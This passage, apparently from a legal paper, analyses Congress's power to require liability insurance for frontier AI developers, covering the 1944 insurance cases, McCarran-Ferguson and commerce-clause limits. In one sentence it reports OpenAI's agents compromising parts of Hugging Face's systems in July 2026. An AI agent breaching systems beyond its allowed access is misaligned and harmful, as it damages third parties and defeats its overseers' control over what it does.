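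Some insurers wanted federal control. Senator John Dryden, who was also president of the insurer Prudential, introduced a bill for federal licences that would have let an insurer operate in a state regardless of that state's prohibitions. Louis Brandeis, then a lawyer for policyholders and later a Supreme Court justice, said in 1905 that the bill's sole purpose must have been to free the companies from careful state commissioners.

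### The fire insurers' cartel

The federal government finally forced the courts to decide whether insurance was interstate commerce by bringing a criminal prosecution under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against price-fixing and monopoly. It indicted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, its nearly 200 member companies and 27 individuals. The members were stock companies, which belong to shareholders rather than policyholders, and sold fire insurance and related cover in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia.

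According to the indictment, the members controlled 90% of stock companies' sales in those six states. Nationally, stock companies took about 85% of fire insurance premiums. If that share held in the South, the members had roughly 77% of the whole market there.

The government accused them of fixing premiums and agents' commissions, and of punishing anyone who did business outside the group. They allegedly prevented other insurers from buying reinsurance, barred independent agents who also represented an outside company from representing members, and boycotted customers who bought from outsiders. Inspection and rating bureaus in five of the six states, along with local boards of agents, policed the arrangement.

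The defendants did not deny that the Sherman Act forbade this sort of conduct, but argued that the Act covered only "trade or commerce" and that fire insurance was neither. The federal trial court in Georgia thought that the Supreme Court's earlier decisions required it to agree, and dismissed the indictment without a trial. On appeal, the Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether Congress could regulate insurance sold across state lines, and whether it had done so in the Sherman Act. The Court did not decide whether the companies had fixed prices.

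Justices Owen Roberts and Stanley Reed did not take part. Four of the remaining seven joined in reversing the trial court.

### Justice Black's argument

Justice Hugo Black began with the ordinary meaning of "commerce". In 1787, he wrote, the word included trade, meaning business in which people "bought and sold, bargained and contracted". Selling insurance fits that description, so anyone who wanted to exclude it had a heavy burden of proof.

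He then described how the industry worked. American insurers had more than $37 billion in assets, about the value of all the country's farmland and farm buildings, and employed 524,000 experienced workers. Only 18 of the nearly 200 companies in the case had their head offices in the six states, while 127 had theirs in New York, Pennsylvania or Connecticut. From 1931 to 1941, local agents for stock companies in the six states collected $488 million in premiums and sent most of it to head offices elsewhere, which sent back $215 million to pay losses. Letters, reports and policy forms went back and forth too. Black saw all of this as one continuous stream. The policies drew on a common fund to which people in many states contributed.

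Black next had to deal with 75 years of decisions, all of which, he noted, had concerned state laws. A formula the Court had devised to protect state power was not a reliable guide to the limits of federal power.

Black also answered Field's reasons for the formula. Field had said that policies were not goods that anyone could ship. Black replied that the Court had let Congress regulate other intangible things, such as telegraph messages. Field had also called policies local contracts. Black conceded that an insurance contract by itself is not interstate commerce, but he thought a court should look at the whole transaction, from the first negotiation to the payment of a claim. Otherwise few businesses would count as interstate, because most depend on sales that happen in one place.

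White and McKenna had feared that states would lose all control over insurance if it counted as commerce. Black replied that this did not follow, because one business can have local activities that a state regulates and interstate activities that Congress regulates. States can also regulate some interstate matters until Congress acts.

Finally, Black listed things that the Court already treated as interstate commerce, including driving a stolen car from Iowa to South Dakota, carrying five quarts of whiskey across a state line for personal use, and diseased cattle wandering between Georgia and Florida. He reasoned that if these counted, it would be hard to exclude a national insurance company. The Court had never put a business that operated across state lines wholly beyond Congress's power, and Black refused to make an exception for insurance.

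He relied on the breadth of the Sherman Act, which forbids "every" contract or conspiracy that restrains interstate trade. He found no sign that Congress meant to exempt insurers when it passed the Act in 1890. He said that if competition was bad for insurance, as the companies claimed, they should ask Congress for an exemption.

Black's account of the business is persuasive, and his point about the earlier cases seems right. His reading of the Sherman Act is weaker. By 1890 the Court had been saying for two decades that insurance was not commerce, and one senator mentioned this during the debates. A Congress that wanted to cover insurers would have had good reason to name them. That is an objection to applying the 1890 statute, and a new law that named insurance would avoid it.

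### The dissents

Chief Justice Harlan Stone thought the case was about contracts, and that a New York company did not engage in interstate commerce by issuing a policy in New York on a building in New Jersey. If the owner then mailed the premium across state lines to New York, Congress could regulate the payment, but only under its power over communication and transport. He thought that writing a million such policies would make no difference. In his view, the Sherman Act dealt with competition in marketing goods and services, and an insurance contract supplied neither goods nor services.

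Stone also objected to upsetting a settled rule. He argued that settling a rule is often more important than settling it correctly, especially where Congress can already act. States had built up detailed systems of insurance law, and the government admitted that the decision would invalidate statutes in at least five states. Congress had prepared nothing to replace them. Stone expected years of litigation over what states could still tax and regulate.

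Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Stone's opinion and wrote a short one of his own. He had no doubt that Congress could regulate insurance, at least as far as it could regulate farming, but he thought the Congress of 1890 had not meant to.

Jackson, who dissented only in part, agreed with Black that modern insurance is in fact commerce, and that it is interstate commerce when companies conduct it across state lines. He would have had no misgivings about saying so if the question had been new. But the Court, Congress and the states had long acted on the "fiction" that insurance was not commerce, and states had raised $123 million from premium taxes in 1943 under that arrangement. Jackson would have kept the fiction for as long as Congress accepted it, and abandoned it if Congress passed a law to regulate insurance.

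Jackson also offered a way to decide the case without overruling any precedent. Congress can forbid conduct that substantially burdens interstate commerce even if the conduct is not itself commerce. Prosecutors could therefore use the Sherman Act against insurers whose boycotts or threats unreasonably restrained interstate trade in something other than insurance. He preferred this approach because it would leave state insurance law intact. If the Court called insurance interstate commerce, the states could lose power over it even where Congress had not meant to take it.

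The ruling is less fragile than its four-to-three vote makes it look, because all three dissenters accepted that Congress could regulate at least much of the insurance business. The justices split over the Sherman Act and over whether to abandon the old label. Stone, the most cautious dissenter, would have let Congress regulate insurance contracts only where they affected interstate communication, transport or other interstate transactions. A modern statute on AI insurance would probably meet even his test if Congress first found that uninsured AI disasters would disrupt interstate trade.

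### Polish National Alliance

The Court decided a second insurance case the same day, 5 June 1944, without dissent. The Polish National Alliance was a fraternal society in Chicago that sold life, disability and accident cover to Americans of Polish descent. It had 1,817 lodges across 27 states, the District of Columbia and Manitoba, Canada, and more than three-quarters of its nearly 273,000 insurance certificates belonged to people outside Illinois. After it refused to bargain collectively with its employees, the National Labor Relations Board ordered it to stop its unfair labour practices.

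In *Polish Alliance v. Labor Board* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court did not need to decide whether insurance was commerce, because the federal labour statute covers practices "affecting commerce", which is broader than the Sherman Act's wording. Frankfurter, writing for the Court, reasoned that a strike in Chicago would interrupt a steady flow of bills, policies and loans into and out of Illinois. The strike would also hurt the businesses the Alliance invested in, since the Alliance had bought more than $11 million of securities in 1941. Even if this dispute was small, Congress could consider the combined effect of similar disputes around the country.

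Like Black, Frankfurter distinguished the *Paul* cases because they had concerned state power. But he was more careful to limit the argument, warning that Congress could not regulate everything just because almost any activity in a modern economy has some effect in another state. Black, joined by Justices William Douglas and Frank Murphy, wrote separately to agree with the result, but he would have relied on the simpler ground that insurance is itself commerce.

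Under the two cases, Congress can justify regulating insurance across state lines as interstate commerce, or regulating insurance because of its effects on other commerce. Eight justices accepted the effects reasoning or reached the same result in *Polish Alliance*, so a law that also relied on effects would not depend entirely on the four votes for Black's opinion.

### Was insurance commerce in 1787?

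Originalists hold that the Constitution's words keep the meaning they had when the country adopted them. Some, such as Robert Natelson, argue that insurance was not "commerce" in 1787. If they are right, the first step in Black's argument fails, although he presented it as an appeal to history.

The narrow reading has some merit. A merchant who ships cloth is trading, while the person who insures the cloth promises to pay if the ship sinks. That promise helps trade happen but isn't obviously trade itself, and the same could be said of a warehouse's or a lawyer's services. Under Black's definition, commerce also includes every business in which people bargain and make contracts. That would cover nearly all paid work and make it harder to see why the Constitution gave Congress a list of separate economic powers.

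Black's evidence on this point was also thin. He referred to the dictionaries and encyclopaedias of the period but did not quote any. His footnote cited an 1824 Supreme Court case and a book from 1937.

His best historical evidence came from Alexander Hamilton. In 1791, while defending the constitutionality of a national bank, Hamilton wrote that there was "little if any question" that the power over foreign commerce included regulating insurance policies. He was not neutral, since he wanted a broad reading of federal power. But he offered insurance as an example his readers would accept, a strange choice if they thought it plainly lay outside commerce.

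Hamilton was writing about foreign commerce, to which the most obviously connected policies are those on ships and their cargoes. His remark is therefore good evidence against *Hooper*, where the Court held that even marine insurance was not commerce, but weaker evidence that Congress could regulate fire insurance on a house in Georgia. An AI developer's liability policy would fall between the two, and closer to the cargo policy if the model is on sale in every state.

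Another reply does not depend on what people thought about insurance in 1787. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1824 that commerce meant commercial intercourse "in all its branches", and in a later telegraph case the Court held that the federal power adapts to new developments. On this view, the founders gave Congress power over a subject that has since grown. Many originalists could accept that much, since a telegraph is a new way of doing something old, but they would still object that a new kind of business does not become commerce just because it is large.

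Even if insurance was not commerce in 1787, Congress might regulate it as a means of protecting commerce. Black tied this idea to the Necessary and Proper Clause in his *Polish Alliance* opinion. A critic would therefore have to reject both the 1944 ruling that insurance is commerce and the modern rule that Congress may regulate activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's decision whatever they think of the history, so the originalist argument could defeat an AI insurance mandate only if the justices reconsidered their precedents.

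### What the 1944 rulings allow

Suppose a developer in San Francisco buys a liability policy from an insurer in Connecticut, which passes part of the risk to a reinsurer in London. Premiums, safety reports and claims would all cross state or national borders. Under Black's reasoning, Congress can regulate all of these dealings, including the insurance contract, so it could set the rules on exclusions, cancellation and capital that a mandate would need.

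A developer might try to avoid federal regulation by setting up its own insurer in California and keeping every transaction inside the state. *South-Eastern Underwriters* would not directly cover that arrangement, because the companies in that case did a substantial part of their business across state lines. The reasoning in *Polish Alliance* probably would, because an insurer's failure to pay after a national cyberattack would affect businesses far outside California.

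Congress would also have to state clearly that it meant to regulate insurance. Stone and Frankfurter objected to reading that intention into a general statute, and in 1945 Congress responded to the decision with a law that makes clear wording even more important.

The 1944 rulings do much less to support the duty to buy insurance. They concerned companies that were already selling insurance and an employer that already had staff. The fire insurers' customers wanted policies, and the government accused the companies of coercing them in their choice of insurer. None of the justices had to consider whether Congress could order someone to buy insurance, the central question in the health care case of 2012.

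## The 1945 law that left insurance to the states

Nine months after *South-Eastern Underwriters*, Congress returned most insurance regulation to the states. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, which became law on 9 March 1945, lets the states continue to regulate and tax insurance, and forbids courts to read a general federal law as overriding state insurance law. Because the Act is an ordinary statute that Congress can override with another, it doesn't stop Congress from requiring AI developers to carry insurance. However, a conflicting state insurance law could prevail over a carelessly worded mandate.

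State officials and insurers worried that if the Sherman Act's general ban on restraints of trade covered insurers, any other federal law about commerce might too, including laws whose drafters had never thought about insurance. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, called it "a sort of catch-all provision" for federal laws that might affect insurers without Congress knowing it. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted him in *Barnett Bank of Marion County, N. A. v. Nelson* (1996).

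### The five sections

The Act is now chapter 20 of the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title. Section 1011 declares that state regulation and taxation of insurance are in the public interest, and that silence from Congress is no barrier to either. After the 1944 ruling, insurers could have challenged state insurance laws under the commerce clause's implied limit on the states, but Section 1011 rules out that argument.

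Section 1012(a) makes insurers subject to state law. Section 1012(b), which matters most for an AI mandate, bars courts from reading an act of Congress to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance, unless the federal act "specifically relates to the business of insurance". State taxes and fees on insurance get the same protection.

Section 1012(b) also applies the federal antitrust laws to insurance only where state law does not regulate it. Section 1013 suspended those laws until the middle of 1948, which gave the states time to act. It left the Sherman Act in force against boycotts, coercion and intimidation, the kind of conduct the southern fire insurers were accused of. A 2021 amendment took most health insurance out of the exemption. The remaining exemption could be useful for AI because insurers could pool their loss data under state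 supervision while no single company has had many claims.

Section 1014 keeps federal labour law in force for insurers, including the statute the Court had applied to the Polish National Alliance. Section 1015 counts the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and Guam as states.

### Prudential v. Benjamin

Prudential, whose president had once wanted a federal licence that would override state prohibitions, soon challenged a South Carolina tax in court. The state charged out-of-state insurers 3% of the premiums they earned there and exempted its own insurers. Prudential's bill for 1944 was $19,676.94. The company argued that the tax discriminated against interstate commerce, that the commerce clause forbade such taxes, and that Congress therefore could not permit them.

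In *Prudential v. Benjamin* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both South Carolina's tax and the 1945 Act without dissent. Justice Wiley Rutledge assumed that the tax was discriminatory but thought this made no difference. He reasoned that the Commerce Clause grants power to Congress, and that its implied limit on the states applies when Congress has not acted. Prudential's reading would have turned the grant into a restriction on Congress. Since Congress could have favoured local trade itself, it could also let South Carolina do so. Rutledge quickly rejected the company's other arguments, including one that Congress had unlawfully delegated its power to the states.

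The decision helps supporters of a federal mandate as much as it helped South Carolina. Rutledge wrote that Congress had removed obstacles to state regulation except where the Act "or future legislation" expressly provided otherwise. Because Congress can leave insurance regulation to the states, it can also take back the part that concerns AI developers. It could let each state set its own minimum coverage for developers without violating the commerce clause, though a state that treated out-of-state companies unfairly might still violate equal protection.

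### When state insurance law beats federal law

Valid federal law normally overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, or by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room to regulate. Courts also find a conflict if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

Under the 1945 Act, some state insurance laws prevail over federal law, hence the name reverse pre-emption. A state law prevails under the Act only if the federal law does not specifically relate to the business of insurance, the state enacted its own law to regulate that business, and the federal law would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law. Otherwise the normal pre-emption rules apply, and the state law may still stand if the two laws don't conflict.

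*Barnett Bank* shows how little it takes for a federal law to relate specifically to insurance. A 1916 federal statute let national banks sell insurance in towns of up to 5,000 people. Florida prohibited most banks from doing so, and in 1993, just after Barnett Bank bought an insurance agency, the state's insurance commissioner ordered the agency to stop selling. Two lower courts sided with Florida because they thought the 1916 statute was about banking.

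The justices unanimously reversed. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a statute can relate specifically to more than one thing, just as a ban on dogs in city parks relates to both dogs and parks. The 1916 statute mentioned insurance companies, premiums and policies, so Congress had clearly not affected the industry by accident. Breyer also rejected Florida's argument that Congress had to write something like "state law is pre-empted". In his view, the 1945 Act mainly protects states against inadvertent interference, and the Court gave bankruptcy law as an example of a general statute that might interfere in this way.

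The 1945 Act protects a state law from a general federal law only if the state law regulates insurance. In *SEC v. National Securities, Inc.* (1969), the Supreme Court considered a merger of insurers that Arizona's insurance director had approved. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces federal law on company shares, said that shareholders had received misleading information and asked the courts to undo the merger. National Securities and the other defendants argued that the Act protected Arizona's approval law from federal interference. The Court held that the Act protects laws about the relationship between an insurer and its policyholders, and that Arizona's rules protecting shareholders were securities regulation, even though the shares were in an insurer.

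In *United States Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Supreme Court had to draw a finer distinction. When American Druggists' Insurance Company failed in 1986, the federal government claimed more than $10.7 million on bonds the company had issued. A general federal statute gave the government's claims first priority, but Ohio's law on failed insurers ranked them fifth, behind administrative costs, certain wages, claims under policies and general creditors.

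The Supreme Court split 5–4. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a policy is worthless unless the insurer pays, so a law that helps policyholders collect from a failed insurer regulates the business of insurance. Ohio could therefore put policyholders and the costs of the liquidation ahead of the federal government, but not employees and general creditors, whose claims had too little to do with insurance. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that a law ranking creditors either regulates insurance or does not, and that there was no insurance business left to regulate by the time Ohio's law applied.

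Kennedy's all-or-nothing approach would be easier to apply, but Blackmun's better fits a statute that protects laws according to their purpose. The ruling also matters for any federal backstop. If the government paid the victims of an AI disaster and then tried to recover the money from a failed insurer in a state with Ohio's rules, it would be paid only after everyone with a claim under the insurer's policies, unless the AI statute expressly gave it higher priority.

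The same test could weaken the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state duties. If the bill became law without specifically addressing insurance, a state might still require insurers to collect certain safety evidence before selling an AI liability policy. That rule would govern how insurers select and price risks, so the state would have a good argument that the 1945 Act protects the rule. A state law that only required developers to buy insurance would be a harder case, because it would regulate the customer rather than the insurer.

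The Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* concerned the last part of the test. Humana had promised to pay 80% of its Nevada policyholders' hospital charges above a deductible. The policyholders said that it had secretly negotiated discounts and kept the savings. On a hypothetical $10,000 bill, a patient would pay $2,000, which would be 40% of the hospital's real price if Humana's discount had reduced it to $5,000. The policyholders sued under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, which allows triple damages. Nevada law also prohibited the fraud, but it provided for ordinary compensation and punitive damages rather than triple damages.

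Humana argued that the 1945 Act barred RICO from applying. The Court held that federal law may apply to insurance if it supports state regulation without frustrating a declared state policy or disturbing the way the state administers its rules. As *McCarran-Ferguson Act No Defense Against RICO*, a law journal note, points out, the Court rejected both the view that federal law must stay out of insurance altogether and the view that it may apply whenever it does not directly conflict with state law. RICO punished conduct that Nevada already prohibited, so the suit could proceed. In *Fabe*, by contrast, the federal and state laws conflicted over who got paid first, and both sides agreed that applying the federal law would impair Ohio's.

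### Two ways to write the mandate

Suppose Congress enacts only this clause: "No developer may train a covered model without $X of liability cover." A court would probably hold that it specifically relates to insurance because it names liability cover, and under *Barnett Bank* it wouldn't matter that the clause is mainly about AI. A state could reply that the 1916 statute in that case set rules for selling policies and this clause doesn't. The dispute may have little practical effect, because a developer that buys a policy its state allows obeys both laws.

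If a state regulator refused to approve any policy large enough, the bare clause would not let an insurer sell one anyway, and the developer would have to stop training. The developer could argue that the state was obstructing a federal purpose. But the clause's most obvious purpose is to prevent uninsured training, and the regulator's refusal would not obstruct that.

A longer version could also fix the policy's terms by requiring cover for harm to third parties, forbidding exclusions for cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and letting the insurer cancel only after 90 days' notice. Because this version plainly relates to the business of insurance, the 1945 Act would not shield state laws from it, and ordinary pre-emption would apply. Ordinary pre-emption would still not displace every state rule that might cause difficulty.

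Most states require licensed insurers to file their policy wording, in documents called forms, with regulators, who can reject them. Insurers have already filed exclusions for AI. A developer could satisfy the bare clause with a policy containing such an exclusion, if the policy's limit was high enough. The longer version would forbid the exclusion if it removed the required cover. A state's earlier approval would be no defense, because approval allows an insurer to use a form but doesn't require it to. If a regulator rejected the form that Congress required, state and federal law would conflict, and federal law should prevail.

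Some state rules limit what insurance can cover. Under California's insurance code, insurers are not liable for losses caused by a policyholder's wilful act, and the state's courts do not let insurers pay punitive damages. Neither version of the mandate clearly changes this. Under California law, the developer itself would therefore have to pay the punitive damages that Weil wants after near misses. That may be what he wants, since the developer would bear the full penalty, but the insurer would not have the same reason to prevent near misses.

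State laws on rates could interfere with the purpose of a mandate. They commonly forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if they differ in ways the risk does not justify. An insurer that gave a careful AI laboratory a 50% discount might have to defend it with loss data that doesn't exist yet. Neither version of the mandate regulates rates, so the state rule would probably survive. Congress might therefore want to explicitly allow insurers to base premiums on safety evaluations.

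Surplus-lines insurers make licensing less of a problem. They have no licence in the customer's state, but may cover risks there that licensed insurers won't take. They usually sell through a specially licensed broker and are exempt from most rules on rates and policy forms. A 2010 federal statute, the Nonadmitted and Reinsurance Reform Act, leaves regulation of these sales to the policyholder's home state, which for a company based in San Francisco would normally be California. The Act also lets brokers skip the usual search for a licensed insurer if a large commercial buyer asks them to in writing.

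Large, unusual AI policies would probably come from surplus-lines insurers, which are not licensed in the buyer's state. A mandate that accepted only insurers licensed in the developer's state would therefore exclude many of the most likely sellers. If it accepted any insurer, developers could buy from a financially weak company abroad. Congress could accept surplus-lines insurers that met a federal standard of financial strength and leave the rest of their supervision unchanged.

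One more sentence would resolve most of these conflicts: "This section specifically relates to the business of insurance and supersedes any state law that prevents an insurer from issuing, or a developer from obtaining, a policy that meets its requirements." Under *Barnett Bank*, Congress doesn't strictly need the first half, but including it has no downside and would avoid a year or two of argument. The second half would help even the bare clause, because a state could no longer block every policy that met the federal minimum.

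The sentence would leave some disputes about what "prevents" means. A regulator who takes 18 months to review a form hasn't refused it, but the developer has no policy in the meantime. Congress could set a review deadline after which the insurer may sell the policy. It should also expressly preserve state solvency rules, or an insurer that lost its licence for having too little capital might claim a federal right to keep selling. State regulators could keep enforcing those rules, but Congress could not order them to enforce the federal terms.

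### Could developers insure each other?

Congress has already overridden state insurance law for companies that cannot find liability coverage. After product liability insurance became expensive and scarce in the 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1981 that let manufacturers and sellers form their own insurers. The Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 extended this option to most kinds of commercial liability.

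The insurer, called a risk retention group, belongs to the businesses it insures, which must face similar or related liability because of what they make or do. The group needs a liability insurer's licence from one state, which supervises it. It may then operate nationwide, because the Act exempts it from most laws in other states that would forbid or regulate its operations. Those states can still tax its premiums, enforce their rules against unfair claims handling, and ask a court to stop it from operating if its finances are hazardous.

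Frontier developers would probably qualify, since they face similar claims over similar products. They could form a group without a mandate or any new law. The group could write its own policy wording, subject to its home state's rules, and would not need 50 sets of approvals. It could insure only liability to others, so it could not pay for a developer's own stolen models or ruined data centres. The developers could not exclude a rival solely to gain a competitive advantage over it.

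The group's capital is a bigger problem. If five developers each contributed $1 billion, a single $20 billion claim would be four times the size of the fund. Groups of doctors or trucking firms work because most members have no serious claim in a given year, but AI developers use similar methods and might share the same weakness. One new way to bypass safeguards could produce claims against all five at once. The group could buy reinsurance, but then it would again depend on outside insurers to cover a risk they find hard to price.

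Victims would also have less protection if the group failed. States run guaranty funds, which pay some of the claims against insolvent insurers, but the 1986 Act keeps risk retention groups out of them. This exclusion would matter little in a catastrophe, since the funds usually cap each claim at a modest sum, but it would matter more to a small clinic with a $200,000 loss.

However, the members would have a strong reason to watch each other, because each would lose money if another had an accident. Each also knows far more about training AI models than an ordinary insurer does. But they are competitors, and a developer might refuse to show its unreleased models to a committee of rivals. A group could keep some of the benefit of mutual monitoring by hiring independent evaluators, so that members would not have to share secrets with each other. Smaller developers have another option under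 the 1986 Act, which lets similar businesses form a purchasing group and buy cover together from an outside insurer.

A federal mandate would have to specify whether a policy from a risk retention group satisfies it. The 1986 Act lets states decide this for their own financial responsibility laws. If Congress accepted such policies without setting a capital requirement, developers could form a group with little capital and insure each other in name only, leaving victims little better off than before.

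## Whether building frontier AI falls within the commerce power

An AI insurance mandate would mainly regulate the companies that have to buy the policies, so Congress needs power over the business of building AI as well as over insurance. It almost certainly has that power over a company that sells a frontier model to customers around the country. Its power is less clear over a company that keeps its model in-house, and least clear over a university laboratory that trains a model purely for research.

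### Three kinds of activity

The modern rules on the commerce power come from the case of Alfonso Lopez, a 12th-grade student who carried a handgun into Edison High School in San Antonio in March 1992. Texas charged him, but dropped the case the next day after federal agents charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990, which made it a federal crime to have a gun in a school zone. Lopez argued that Congress had no power to pass that law, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

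In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), Chief Justice William Rehnquist sorted the activities Congress may regulate under the commerce clause into three categories. The first is the use of the channels of interstate commerce, such as roads, rivers and telephone lines. Courts also treat the internet as a channel. Congress can forbid people to send things through these channels, and Kenneth Thomas of the Congressional Research Service gives lottery tickets and adulterated food as early examples.

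The second category covers the instrumentalities of commerce, such as trucks and aircraft, and people and things that move between states. Congress may protect them even if the threat comes from within one state. The third covers activities, including local ones, that substantially affect interstate commerce. Carrying a gun into a school fit neither of the first two categories, so the government had to defend its law under the third.

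### How small activities add up

A court applying the third category adds together the effects of everyone who does the same thing. If one person's activity has an effect *e* on interstate trade, and *n* people do it, the court asks whether *n × e* is substantial, however small *e* is.

Federal rules allowed Roscoe Filburn, the Ohio farmer in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), to plant 11.1 acres of wheat, but he planted 23. The government penalised him $117.11 for the extra 239 bushels. Filburn said he meant to use the extra wheat on his own farm, but the Supreme Court reasoned that a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any. The amount of wheat that farmers used at home varied by more than 20% of average national production, enough to affect prices.

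*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) applied the same reasoning to cannabis. California allowed patients to grow it for medical use, but federal agents destroyed six plants that Diane Monson had grown at home. The Court ruled against her 6–3. It treated producing and consuming a commodity as economic activity, even without a sale. It also thought Congress could rationally fear that home-grown cannabis would enter the illegal national market, and that exempting it would undercut the wider federal ban.

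Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause. In his view, Congress can regulate even noneconomic local activity if that is necessary to make a broader regulation of interstate commerce work.

### Where the Court stopped

In *Lopez*, the government argued that guns in schools harm the economy by leading to violent crime, which is expensive, and by disrupting education, which makes future workers less productive. Rehnquist accepted that these effects might be real but objected that the same reasoning would let Congress regulate anything that might lead to crime or make people less productive, including marriage and child custody. The Court would have had to "pile inference upon inference" to find a link to interstate commerce.

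Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the link between school violence and commerce was fairly obvious. Companies were choosing locations partly by whether they could find educated workers there, so widespread violence in schools was also a commercial problem. He would have asked only whether Congress could rationally have seen a substantial connection between the two.

The same five justices formed the majority in *United States v. Morrison* (2000). Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, said that two football players had raped her, and sued them under a provision of federal law for victims of gender-motivated violence. The Court struck down the provision, emphasising that such violence was not economic activity and again rejecting an argument based on the national cost of crime.

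The case for an AI insurance mandate is safer if it starts with the developer's business. The developer buys chips and electricity, hires engineers, and makes a product to sell. If it carries no insurance, it also saves the premium and leaves strangers to bear part of its costs, so it can undercut a rival that insures. This directly affects a national market even if no disaster ever happens. Supporters could easily repeat the government's mistake if they argue only that a model might cause a catastrophe that would hurt the economy, because that is the costs-of-crime argument with larger losses.

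### Five kinds of AI development

Suppose a hospital in Ohio pays a San Francisco developer to use a model that runs in a Texas data centre. The request, the answer and the payment all cross state lines. This sale falls within the first category, so Congress could forbid uninsured developers to make it. Congress would not need to show that many such sales, taken together, substantially affect interstate commerce.

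A developer that publishes its model's weights for free is almost as easy to regulate. The first category doesn't require a sale, and in 1944 Justice Black gave carrying whiskey across a state line to drink it as an example of interstate commerce. The weights travel to other states over the internet, so Congress could make insurance a condition of publishing them. Congress would have to require the policy before release, though, because the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards.

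Training an unreleased model falls within the third category. Before 1937, the Court might have called training a form of manufacturing and left its regulation to the states. Under *Wickard* and *Raich*, production counts as economic activity, and a company that spends billions of dollars on a future product is plainly engaged in it. The training is part of the company's business even if the company later abandons the model.

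Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case, but *Wickard* is a good precedent for regulating them too. A developer whose own model writes its software does not buy that work from anyone else, just as Filburn, who grew his own wheat, did not buy it. The second category may also help, because Congress can protect computer networks that carry interstate commerce against threats from inside one state, and OpenAI's own agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. But a mandate that covered every internal model because some might attack a network would again depend on a chain of predictions, so the third category is the better basis.

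The case for federal power is weakest for a university or non-profit laboratory that trains a model for research, sells nothing and keeps the model to itself. Non-profit status alone would not exempt the laboratory, since the Polish National Alliance, a fraternal society, lost its commerce power challenge in 1944. But pure research looks less like business than the society's work did. Congress could say that the laboratory buys computing power in a national market, but students buy things too, and the Supreme Court still held in Lopez that carrying a gun into school was not economic activity.

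Scalia's reasoning in *Raich* better supports applying the mandate to research laboratories. If they were exempt, a company could avoid the mandate by moving its riskiest training to a friendly non-profit. A court might accept this argument if Congress had evidence of such arrangements, but otherwise a laboratory would have a respectable argument against being covered.

Whether this case arises depends on the threshold. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover both the research laboratory and the low-revenue start-up, but the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests would exclude most such research laboratories.

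### What the wording can add

The 1990 gun law had no jurisdictional element, which is a phrase in a statute that requires a link to interstate commerce in each case. Congress added one in 1996, limiting the law to guns that had moved in interstate or foreign commerce or otherwise affected it, and lower courts have upheld the new version. Most guns have crossed a state line at some point, so the amendment excluded few.

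An insurance mandate could borrow the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" from the FRONTIER Act, but its reach would depend on the words before that phrase. A ban on uninsured developers selling models "in" interstate commerce would not cover a model that nobody outside the company uses. "In or affecting" would reach much further, as it did in the labour statute that the Court applied to the Polish National Alliance. Congress could also cover anyone who trains a frontier model on chips that have moved in interstate or foreign commerce. Few developers could avoid that wording, since factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips.

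Congress can also add findings, which are statements in the law about the facts behind it. They help most when the link to commerce isn't obvious. In *Lopez*, Rehnquist accepted that Congress normally doesn't have to make findings, but noted that the Court had none to help it see how a gun in a school affected interstate commerce. Findings aren't always enough, however. In *Morrison*, the Court struck down a civil remedy for victims of gender-motivated violence even though Congress had made many findings about the effects of that violence.

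For an AI mandate, the most useful findings would describe the market: how many states each developer sells in, which industries depend on its models, and how much a developer saves by not buying insurance. Estimates of the damage from a catastrophe would help persuade legislators, but they should be secondary in court.

### Justice Thomas's objection

Justice Clarence Thomas would abandon the substantial effects test. In a separate opinion in *Lopez*, he argued that when the states ratified the Constitution, commerce meant buying, selling and bartering, and transporting goods for those purposes. People distinguished it from farming and manufacturing. He added that if Congress could regulate whatever substantially affects commerce, it would hardly have needed its separate powers over bankruptcy, money and patents, because all of these affect commerce too.

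Justice Thomas also objected to adding together the effects of many activities on commerce, because a law's defenders can always describe the activity broadly enough to make the total large. One student's gun has no measurable effect on trade, but all guns in all schools might. He repeated this criticism in *Morrison*, and in his *Raich* dissent he warned that if Congress could regulate Monson's marijuana plants, it could regulate virtually anything.

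The point about the other listed powers is the strongest of these, and the modern cases don't really answer it. The historical claim is less secure. Kenneth Thomas notes that some scholars find a second founding-era meaning of "commerce" that included manufacturing and farming connected with trade. He also says that the framers' contemporaries wrote mostly about foreign trade, so evidence of their views on production inside a state is limited.

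If the justice's view prevailed, training a model in a data centre would probably count as manufacturing, and Congress could not regulate it directly. Congress could still regulate interstate sales of access, which are commerce on any definition. Banning sales by uninsured developers would press every company that needs customers to buy insurance, but developers could wait until after training to buy it, leaving accidents during training uncovered. Even that ban would be at risk if the Court also revived an overruled 1918 decision that struck down a ban on shipping goods made with child labour because the law's real aim was to control factories.

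Congress might also be able to regulate training through imports. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026), the government's Supreme Court filing about company ownership reports, argues that Congress has broader power over foreign commerce than over interstate commerce and can set conditions on the entry of foreign goods. On that reasoning, Congress could allow imports of advanced chips only for developers that carry insurance. No court has considered such a condition, and it would not cover chips made in the United States.

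No other justice joined Thomas's opinions in these three cases, so his objection is mainly a long-term risk.

### The Corporate Transparency Act cases

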